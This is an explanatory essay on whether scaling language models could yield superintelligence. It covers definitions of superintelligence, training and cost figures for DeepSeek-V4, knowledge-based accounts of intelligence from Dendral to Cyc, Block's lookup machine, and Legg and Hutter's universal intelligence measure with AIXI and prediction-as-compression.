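# What intelligence is, and whether scaling yields superintelligence

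## What superintelligence means and how language models are scaled

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human. Some writers have considered biological routes to one, such as genetic selection, but nearly all discussion now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), particularly large language models. These are programs that learn to continue a text by training on huge quantities of text, and people use them to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. For about a decade, developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and more recently by having them write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Researchers disagree about whether continuing to scale models in these ways would lead to superintelligence, partly because of an older disagreement about what intelligence is.

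### Superintelligence and human-level AI

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the word for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field that matters to us. In his earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a superintelligence had to be much cleverer than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) points out that a definition has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, can predict the shapes of proteins, which no biologist can do by hand, but it can do very little else.

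Bostrom's wording leaves open how such an intellect would work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book's third chapter, lists three forms he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Faster chips and more copies of a program fairly directly increase speed and collective size, but most of the argument about scaling is about quality.

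"Greatly exceeds" is also vague. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, across virtually all domains of human activity and perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Without some such limit, a large enough group with good enough tools could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The system being tested may itself consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

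Nobody could run this contest, and Genewein and colleagues concede that measuring general ability beyond the human range with a finite test is an unsolved problem. Their standard is still useful for showing how much definitions of superintelligence differ. A system at expert level in every field would outdo any single person across the full range of fields, so a lenient reader of Bostrom might call it superintelligent, but it would fall well short of the DeepMind standard. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every fact about such a system and still give different dates for superintelligence, because they define it differently.

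The systems of 2026 do not meet either definition. Genewein and colleagues list several of these systems' feats, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also find clear limits in how current models go on learning after training, handle very long tasks and plan robustly. Like AlphaFold, these systems perform far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others, but across a wider range of tasks.

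Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower threshold than superintelligence. It means a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects rival definitions, including the ability to do most economically valuable work, the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and scores on test batteries that psychologists designed for people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the human yardstick. It argues that people differ too much in schooling, culture and tools to give a fixed reference point, and that human competence is fitted to too narrow a range of tasks to serve as a model of generality. This objection is more serious for proving theorems about AGI than for using human level as a rough marker, because one can still take a list of tasks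 and find the median human score. Current models already exceed people at many tasks, so the first system to qualify as "human-level" will be level with humans only at the tasks it does worst.

### How developers make and use a language model

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger, V4-Pro, reads and writes text as tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one, from a vocabulary of about 128,000. It is a neural network, a stack of layers (61 in this case) that turn the tokens into numbers and transform those numbers step by step. Its 1.6 trillion parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine each transformation. Most layers hold 384 separate blocks, called experts, and the network selects six of them for each token, so it uses only about 49 billion parameters per token. The network's output is an estimated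 probability, for each token in the vocabulary, that this token comes next.

Pretraining sets the parameters. The developer feeds the network real text, compares its guesses with the tokens that came next, and computes the loss, which measures how bad the guesses were. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. DeepSeek did this with 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which means at least about 350,000 rounds of adjustment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text but has absorbed a great deal of information because doing so improves its predictions.

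The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's algorithm adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. In the older form, people rated the answers. Increasingly, answers are rated by a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests that determines whether an answer is right. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single model to imitate them all. For tasks with no clear right answer, it had the model itself grade attempts against written criteria. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, and reinforcement learning refines how the model reasons with it.

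After training, the parameters stay fixed. The model answers a question one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Writing out intermediate steps can help because the network does a limited amount of computation per token. These extra tokens, called reasoning tokens, give the model more computation and partial results to build on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model that answered at once said a sugar cube and made up a justification for each line. Another model, which wrote out its working first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

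DeepSeek offers its models in three modes, one of which answers without writing out its reasoning first. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek penalised length differently for each mode, so how long a model reasons depends partly on its training and partly on the mode chosen when it is used.

### Three things to scale, and what they cost

Developers can therefore add parameters, training data or reasoning tokens. Parameters and data together largely determine training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which for V4-Pro's pretraining gives about 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts such figures into money with a simple formula:

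cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The chip it assumes has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and pretraining typically achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that. At 25 per cent, 10²⁵ operations take about 11 million chip-hours, which would cost about $22 million at an illustrative rent of two dollars per chip-hour. This estimate excludes data, skilled staff and all other computing. With those included, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

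Adding parameters makes a model more expensive both to train and to use, because the chips must hold them in memory and run the active ones for every token. As a rough guide to the cost of use, The Decoder, a technology news site, lists a million tokens of output at $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and $3.48 for the larger V4-Pro. More training data adds costs only before release, when people must find, filter and sometimes write it, and chips must process it.

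Developers must train a model to use reasoning tokens well, but most of the expense of these tokens recurs with each question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that a company cannot spread this expense over more users as it can the cost of training. At The Decoder's prices, 50,000 reasoning tokens cost about 17 cents on V4-Pro and $1.50 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Long reasoning is also disproportionately expensive in the standard network design, because each token's computation draws on all the tokens before it and the total computation grows with the square of the length. Much of the engineering in DeepSeek-V4 is meant to reduce this computation. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token that its predecessor needed.

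All of these costs change over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of using a model with a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that the tests behind the estimate may overstate the ability of small, cheap models. For training, researchers use a measure called effective compute, which counts a doubling in the efficiency of algorithms as equal to a doubling of hardware. Genewein and colleagues put its growth at tenfold a year, which they get by multiplying yearly growth of 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms, then rounding down.

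### The strong and the weak scaling claim

The strong scaling claim is that giving current kinds of systems more parameters, data and reasoning tokens is enough to produce superintelligence. The weak scaling claim is that superintelligence requires both scale and new ideas. People who appear to disagree about whether scaling works are often talking about different claims.

The two best-known sceptics in Transformer's survey of the field, Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever, both deny the strong claim. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that the age of scaling has given way to an age of research, "just with big computers", which is consistent with the weak claim. LeCun prefers a system that learns a model of the physical world from video and other senses,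 which, according to the article, would need far more data than such systems have had so far. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is undecided and gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing before AGI.

One can also reject both claims. The human brain learns from little data and runs on little power, which suggests that a quite different method might reach human-level intelligence without today's data centres. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, since no brain has reached it.

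Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach will not reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Yet they find it hard to deny that, once AGI exists, scaling it up to millions or billions of fast copies would amount to superintelligence.

The strong claim depends heavily on what counts as a new idea. Training models to produce long chains of reasoning was an innovation, but it is now treated as a form of scaling. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current approach, such as continual learning and better memory, from paradigm shifts, such as a wholly different architecture. Someone who regards the evolutions as ordinary engineering will find the strong claim much more plausible than someone who counts each as a new idea, even if both expect the same things to happen.

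### Why the meaning of intelligence matters

The other source of disagreement is what scale is supposed to increase. If intelligence is a stock of knowledge, more data should raise it by supplying more to know, and more parameters should raise it by providing somewhere to keep it. The two DeepSeek models come close to a controlled test of the effect of parameters. They share most of their design and learned from almost the same amount of text, 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but V4-Pro has between five and six times as many parameters. These are some of the scores that *DeepSeek-V4* gives for the base models, before any reinforcement learning:

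| Test | What it asks for | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Facts from memory | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric | Facts from memory | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a supplied passage | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning problems | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 57.4 | 64.5 |

The additional parameters nearly doubled the scores for recalling facts but hardly changed two of the reasoning scores. Both models may be close to the ceiling on those two tests, and the larger model scored seven points higher on MATH, where there was more room to improve. After reinforcement learning, V4-Flash reached results comparable to the larger model's on reasoning tasks when DeepSeek allowed it more reasoning tokens, but it still trailed on factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve acting over many steps. How much the additional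 parameters increased intelligence therefore depends on whether intelligence is taken to include knowledge, because the gain in reasoning was modest and more reasoning tokens could partly replace it.

On a third view, even the larger gains are beside the point. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for judging a system by how quickly and efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of the skills it has. A reporter for Transformer passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, whereas the system that drives Waymo's robot taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Another 200 million miles might well make it a better driver, but they would not show that it had become a faster learner. Similarly, a language model's scores could rise with every addition of data while its ability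 to learn stayed the same.

If intelligence is instead the ability to reach goals in many different environments, any addition that improves results across enough of them counts as an increase in intelligence, whether it came from memory, longer reasoning or faster learning. The learning view doesn't rule out progress through scaling either. A model with fixed parameters can still use a manual or a set of examples that a user puts in its prompt, and DeepSeek's models accept up to a million tokens of input. A defender of scaling can call that learning, but a critic will reply that the parameters haven't changed and that the next user has to supply the manual again.

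## Intelligence as accumulated knowledge

On one account, being intelligent mostly means knowing a great deal. AI researchers built working programs on this idea in the 1970s and 1980s and learned fairly precisely where those programs failed. Psychologists and anthropologists reached related views by studying people. Language models are a new test of the account because they can recall more facts than any person and learned nearly all of them from text people wrote.

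### The knowledge principle

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began work on Dendral, a program that deduced a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. Most AI researchers then thought that a program's power came from its methods of reasoning, but the work on Dendral convinced Feigenbaum that it came from knowledge. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) states this as the knowledge principle: a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Knowledge here includes facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb.

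Their main exhibit is a problem in which Dendral had to find the structure of a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. Each added source of knowledge left fewer structures to consider:

| Knowledge added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
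| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. By that definition, Dendral became more intelligent as it needed to search less. How specific its knowledge was also mattered. First principles removed only a sixth of the remaining candidates, whereas practical rules for reading NMR data removed all but one. The table somewhat overstates the effect of the NMR rules, since they came with extra measurements of the sample that deserve some of the credit.

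On this account, the value of more knowledge depends on how much a program already has. A program needs a minimum amount just to state a problem. From there until it matches a competent practitioner, each piece of knowledge helps more than the last. Programs for many narrow tasks reach that level with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules. Further rules mostly deal with rare cases, so more knowledge of a single field would make a program as good as the field's experts but not much better.

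### MYCIN and Cyc

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred rules. Under one rule, a round bacterium that stains gram-positive and grows in chains is probably a streptococcus, and a number attached to the rule showed how strongly the evidence supported that conclusion.

MYCIN's reasoning procedure was simple. It started with a question, such as the identity of the organism, and found every rule that could answer it. It then checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on other rules, it checked those in the same way, and if no rule could help, it prompted the doctor for the answer. Afterwards it could display the chain of rules behind its advice, so an expert who disagreed could find and fix the faulty rule.

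In a blind comparison in 1979, outside specialists rated MYCIN's treatment choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's own infectious-disease faculty. But hospitals never adopted it for routine care. Consultations took a lot of typing, and nobody had settled who would be responsible for a mistake. MYCIN also had no knowledge outside its rules. The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out that for a patient with cholera it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die before the course ended. Lenat and Feigenbaum found this brittleness in expert systems generally, giving the example of a skin-disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

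People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge, such as the fact that cars don't catch diseases. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers that knowledge. His staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down, in a formal language, what each author had assumed readers already knew. For instance, if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the coke and the ore must each be worth less than the metal.

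Lenat and Feigenbaum thought Cyc would need fewer than a million entries, which would cost about $50 million and take 200 person-years of work, spread over a decade. One of the estimates behind the number of entries was based on the assumption that a person forms four lasting memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 over the 200,000 hours of growing up. They expected that once Cyc had enough entries, it would learn faster by reading than from its staff. After perhaps another decade, it would reach the limits of human knowledge and have to make its own discoveries.

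*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that the project had taken a hundred person-years of labour and held about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten statements about them. The second phase never took over from the first. Cyc found some commercial uses, but its staff went on adding knowledge by hand for decades. A large store of logical statements evidently wasn't enough to let a program read ordinary prose reliably, and people have never put much of what they know into words.

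In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked the hope for a simple route to intelligence with the line "If only our neural net were big enough." Large neural networks have since learned from text much of the common sense that Cyc was meant to contain, without anyone entering it by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong about how a machine would acquire broad knowledge, but their view that it would need a huge amount has held up better.

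### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychologists had meanwhile separated knowledge from the ability to acquire it. Raymond Cattell, who first proposed the distinction in the 1940s, used the term "fluid intelligence" for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next shape in a series. Crystallized intelligence is what a person has learned, and a vocabulary test is a typical measure of it. Fluid scores begin to fall in early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into a person's sixties.

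Cattell held that people develop crystallized intelligence by investing fluid intelligence in learning. A child applies fluid ability to lessons, books and later a job, and what they learn builds up as crystallized intelligence, in amounts that also depend on time, interest and teaching. This would explain why people who do well on tests of one kind of intelligence tend to do well on tests of the other, and why vocabulary is a rough guide to general ability. Vocabulary is an unreliable guide for a language model, because the model's vocabulary comes from text that millions of people used their own fluid ability to produce, and it was trained on far more of that text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

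If Cattell is right, the knowledge principle describes what intelligence produces but not the ability that produces it. Lenat and Feigenbaum would reply that knowledge itself speeds up learning. Lenat's program AM started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and searched for interesting new concepts. It surprised him hundreds of times but eventually stopped making new discoveries, as did its successor, Eurisko, after several thousand hours of computing. He attributed both failures to how little the programs knew at the start. The two positions are compatible, since fluid ability may build up knowledge, which may then make further learning easier.

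### Knowledge inherited from other people

Most of what any person knows came from someone else. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans outdo other animals mainly because each generation inherits skills that no individual could work out alone. On this view, a human brain is much less capable without a culture to learn from. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died of hunger in the Australian interior in 1861. They were eating nardoo, a fern the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but had not learned the preparation that makes it safe.

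In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence than apes or have a special talent for absorbing culture. Small children should outperform apes at everything if the first explanation is right, but only on social tasks if the second is, at least before schooling starts. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and choosing a tool that would work. Social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

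| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution (one of the social tasks) | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Some tasks did not follow the averages. Chimpanzees did far better than children at using a stick to reach a reward (74 per cent against 23), and children did better at working out from a noise or a shape where a reward lay. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be specially good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Much of the children's lead on the social tasks also comes from copying, which was tested in only three trials. Without copying, their lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20.

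The primatologist Frans de Waal objected, in the Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, that humans had tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks found no significant effect of the tester's species. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects.

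The experiment supports only part of the cultural account. Two-year-olds have inherited very little knowledge so far, but they have an unusual ability to acquire it from others. That ability is closer to a capacity for learning than to a stock of facts.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the cultural account to language models in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They describe a model as "a new kind of cultural and social technology" through which people draw on what others have accumulated, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies before it. They consider it a mistake to treat these models mainly as intelligent agents, or as agents in the making. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay by two of the four authors, compares models to libraries and languages.

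The comparison explains where a model's knowledge comes from better than it explains what models now do with that knowledge. A library search could not have produced the proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, because nobody had written it yet. Farrell and his co-authors could answer that markets also produce results that no participant planned. That is true, but it makes the classification less informative, because a technology that can prove new theorems raises most of the questions people ask about intelligent agents.

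### How much a network can store

A neural network does not store each fact in a single place. Learning that "Washington" follows "the capital of the United States is" changes many parameters, which also help produce other facts, so nobody can count facts by inspecting parameters one at a time.

Researchers instead train networks on data whose information content they know, and measure how much of it the networks can reproduce. The unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. A fact that picks out one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts in the form of short lists such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and found that a model can store 2 bits per parameter and no more. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that gives:

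70 billion parameters × 2 bits = 140 billion bits

140 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 17.5 billion bytes, or 17.5 gigabytes

Such a model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each, so the facts amount to an eighth of the file. Even so, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model a tenth the size could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

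Other measurements differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could reproduce them only from memory. They measured about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 31.5 gigabytes for the same 70 billion parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had small networks memorise random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, or 7 gigabytes. The experiments used different networks and different material, so the figures don't directly contradict one another, but they leave an uncertainty of more than fourfold. In these experiments, storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which fits the large gain in factual recall from DeepSeek's smaller model to its larger one.

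These figures are also upper limits, because how much a network retains depends on how often it is trained on each fact as well as on its capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Capacity in bits measures how many facts a network can reproduce. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that intelligence did not consist of knowing facts. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. Someone can recite all the rules and maxims of chess and still play it badly. Ryle argued that playing well could not consist of consulting the maxims first, because a player can also consult them well or badly. If consulting them well required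 consulting further maxims, the player would never move.

Expert systems do stop this regress. MYCIN had no rule about how to apply rules; its program applied them. Lenat and Feigenbaum similarly class strategies of reasoning as more knowledge, which a standard evaluator can carry out. But something in the system must then act without looking up how, which is much of what Ryle was claiming. And if every skill counts as knowledge, the knowledge principle becomes very hard to refute, because any improvement in a program then counts as an improvement in what it "knows".

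Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how to do something is distinct from knowing facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of factual knowledge. A language model stores facts and skills in the same parameters, so its design does not show whether they are distinct, and experiments would have to test whether they can be separated in practice.

### Block's lookup machine

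In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using only stored answers. He aimed the example at the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. If the test lasts an hour, only finitely many conversations are possible, so a large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it searches again for conversations that match everything so far.

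The machine would pass, yet Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its answers belongs to the people who wrote them. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. If Block is right, storing a correct response to everything isn't enough for intelligence, because how a system arrives at its responses also matters. Lenat and Feigenbaum could fairly object that a list of replies lacks the concepts and methods they count as knowledge, but they would then be conceding that how knowledge is organised matters as well as how much of it there is.

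McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes Block's verdict that the table has the intelligence of a toaster. He argues that people need not have written the table's replies. Scientists could have a program that modelled a human mind, and an automatic procedure could convert it into a table of everything it would say. The table would be a faster version of the program, so anyone who considered the program intelligent would need a reason to deny that the table was. This argument weakens Block's appeal to intuition, though it doesn't show that the table thinks. The appeal is weaker still because McDermott estimates that the table would have roughly 10^17,500 entries, and nobody has reliable intuitions about an object that large.

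Block knew that his machine could not be built with any ordinary technology. His own rough count came to 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence means, and that for this purpose a logically possible machine is enough. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that reply and asks what a real machine could do. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the calculation. English carries about five bits of information per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit, so the longest test that a lookup table can cover is about

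seconds = log₂(bits of storage) ÷ 16.7

Shieber supposes that the machine fills a sphere as wide as the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang, and stores one bit in each smallest physically meaningful volume. It would last 37 seconds. Each further second requires a table about 100,000 times as large, so a sphere ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds. If the machine also has to wait for signals to cross it, the limit drops to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

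A system that can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject must therefore work out most of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. It has to compress what it has learned and apply it to new cases. Real language models also have to compress. At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro could store about a tenth of a bit for each token of its training text, whereas a single word carries five bits by Shieber's figures. Morris and colleagues found that smaller models memorised their training data until they reached capacity. As the data grew further, the models memorised less of it and began to generalise. Some theorists define intelligence in terms of compression, through its link with prediction.

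The physical argument holds only if the questions are unpredictable. Shieber shows that if a judge picks 100 questions at random from all possible questions and a system answers 75 sensibly, there is less than about one chance in 500 that it could handle fewer than half of all possible questions. A published test with fixed questions gives no such assurance, because a table of its answers would fit on a memory stick. A language model can recall some answers and work out others, and its score on questions that may have been in its training data does not show how many it recalled.

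## Intelligence as achieving goals in any environment

After comparing many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By this definition, knowledge matters only if an agent can use it, so a library isn't intelligent. They don't care whether a machine succeeds at a huge range of tasks with a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table, whereas Block thought that a machine which only looks up its replies cannot be intelligent, however sensible they are. Legg and Hutter then turned their definition into a formula.

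### Building the measure

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. Each response includes a reward, a number that stands in for a goal. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

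An agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which that total cannot exceed 1. The agent starts without knowing the rules, so learning them quickly generally raises V. V does not depend on how much computing the agent uses.

Legg and Hutter define the "wide range" as every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the series and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

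The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The result is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ is the score of the agent π, the sum runs over every computable environment μ, K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there.

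Suppose that there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | 0.244 |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the generalist, although it earns nothing in two of the three environments. A specialist in only the 5-bit environment would score just 0.03. With equal weights, the generalist would win easily, averaging 0.6 to the specialist's 0.33. The formula therefore favours breadth less directly than the verbal definition suggests, because the score depends heavily on performance in the simplest environments.

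Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, resembles the 5-bit specialist. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so playing it superbly adds little to the score. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner would score higher. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, usually repeats the most rewarding action and occasionally tries another at random. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn simple regularities in many other environments.

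### AIXI, the ideal agent

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined several years earlier. It combines a prediction method with a planning method.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published AIXI's prediction method in 1964. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives each a starting weight that halves with every bit of length. As observations arrive, it lowers the weight of programs that predicted them badly. If the shortest program for the even numbers took 20 bits and the shortest for the polynomial took 40, AIXI would treat the even numbers as about a million times more likely. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states that if the data come from a program of N bits, this method makes fewer than N errors and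 then predicts perfectly.

AIXI uses the same weighted mixture to calculate the expected reward of each possible plan, including how it would respond to later observations. It takes the first step of the best plan, observes what happens and plans again. It explores without special instructions because an action that reveals something useful raises the reward it can expect later. AIXI has the highest average reward across environments under the measure's weights, though other agents can do better in some of them.

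No computer can run AIXI, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. The proof uses a lookup table of AIXI's early moves, long enough that rewards after it ends hardly affect the score. So an agent much like the one Block compared to a toaster could score very near the theoretical maximum. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject any definition of intelligence based on performance alone.

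### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Solomonoff's method connects this theory to language models, which also learn by predicting. A good predictor can be turned into a good compressor with a technique called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the slice belonging to the token that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. Any number inside the final slice identifies the whole text to a receiver who has the same predictor. Likely tokens leave wide slices, and it takes fewer digits to pick out a number in a wide slice:

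bits needed ≈ log₂(1 ÷ p₁) + log₂(1 ÷ p₂) + …

where p₁ is the probability that the predictor gave to the first token, and so on. A token with a predicted probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, this is the same quantity as the loss that developers minimise in pretraining. A lower loss on a text means a shorter encoding of it.

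Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested how far this ability extends beyond text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of images to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a standard format designed for images, compressed the images to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, a standard format designed for sound, compressed the speech to 30.3 per cent.

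However, the receiver also needs the model to decompress the data. Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, but the compressed data and the parameters together were 14 times as large as the original. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) found that much smaller networks can beat standard compressors even when their parameters count towards the compressed size. A model's parameters also add proportionally less as the data grow, so a large model is a reasonable way to compress its own training data. The parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, whereas its 33 trillion training tokens amount to at least 33 terabytes of text.

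Solomonoff's mixture is the ideal case. It contains every computable predictor, so however much data there is, it needs more bits to encode the data than the best of them by at most the length of that predictor's program.

### From pretraining to the ideal, and the gaps in between

Genewein and colleagues use these results to argue that pretraining approximates universal prediction with limited resources. When a network learns to predict data from many sources, training pushes it towards a weighted mixture of predictors for those sources, which it updates as it reads its input. With a wider range of sources and a larger network, the mixture could in principle approach Solomonoff's. Other theoretical work suggests that most of what AIXI does can be built into the predictor. Planning and search would then supply the rest.

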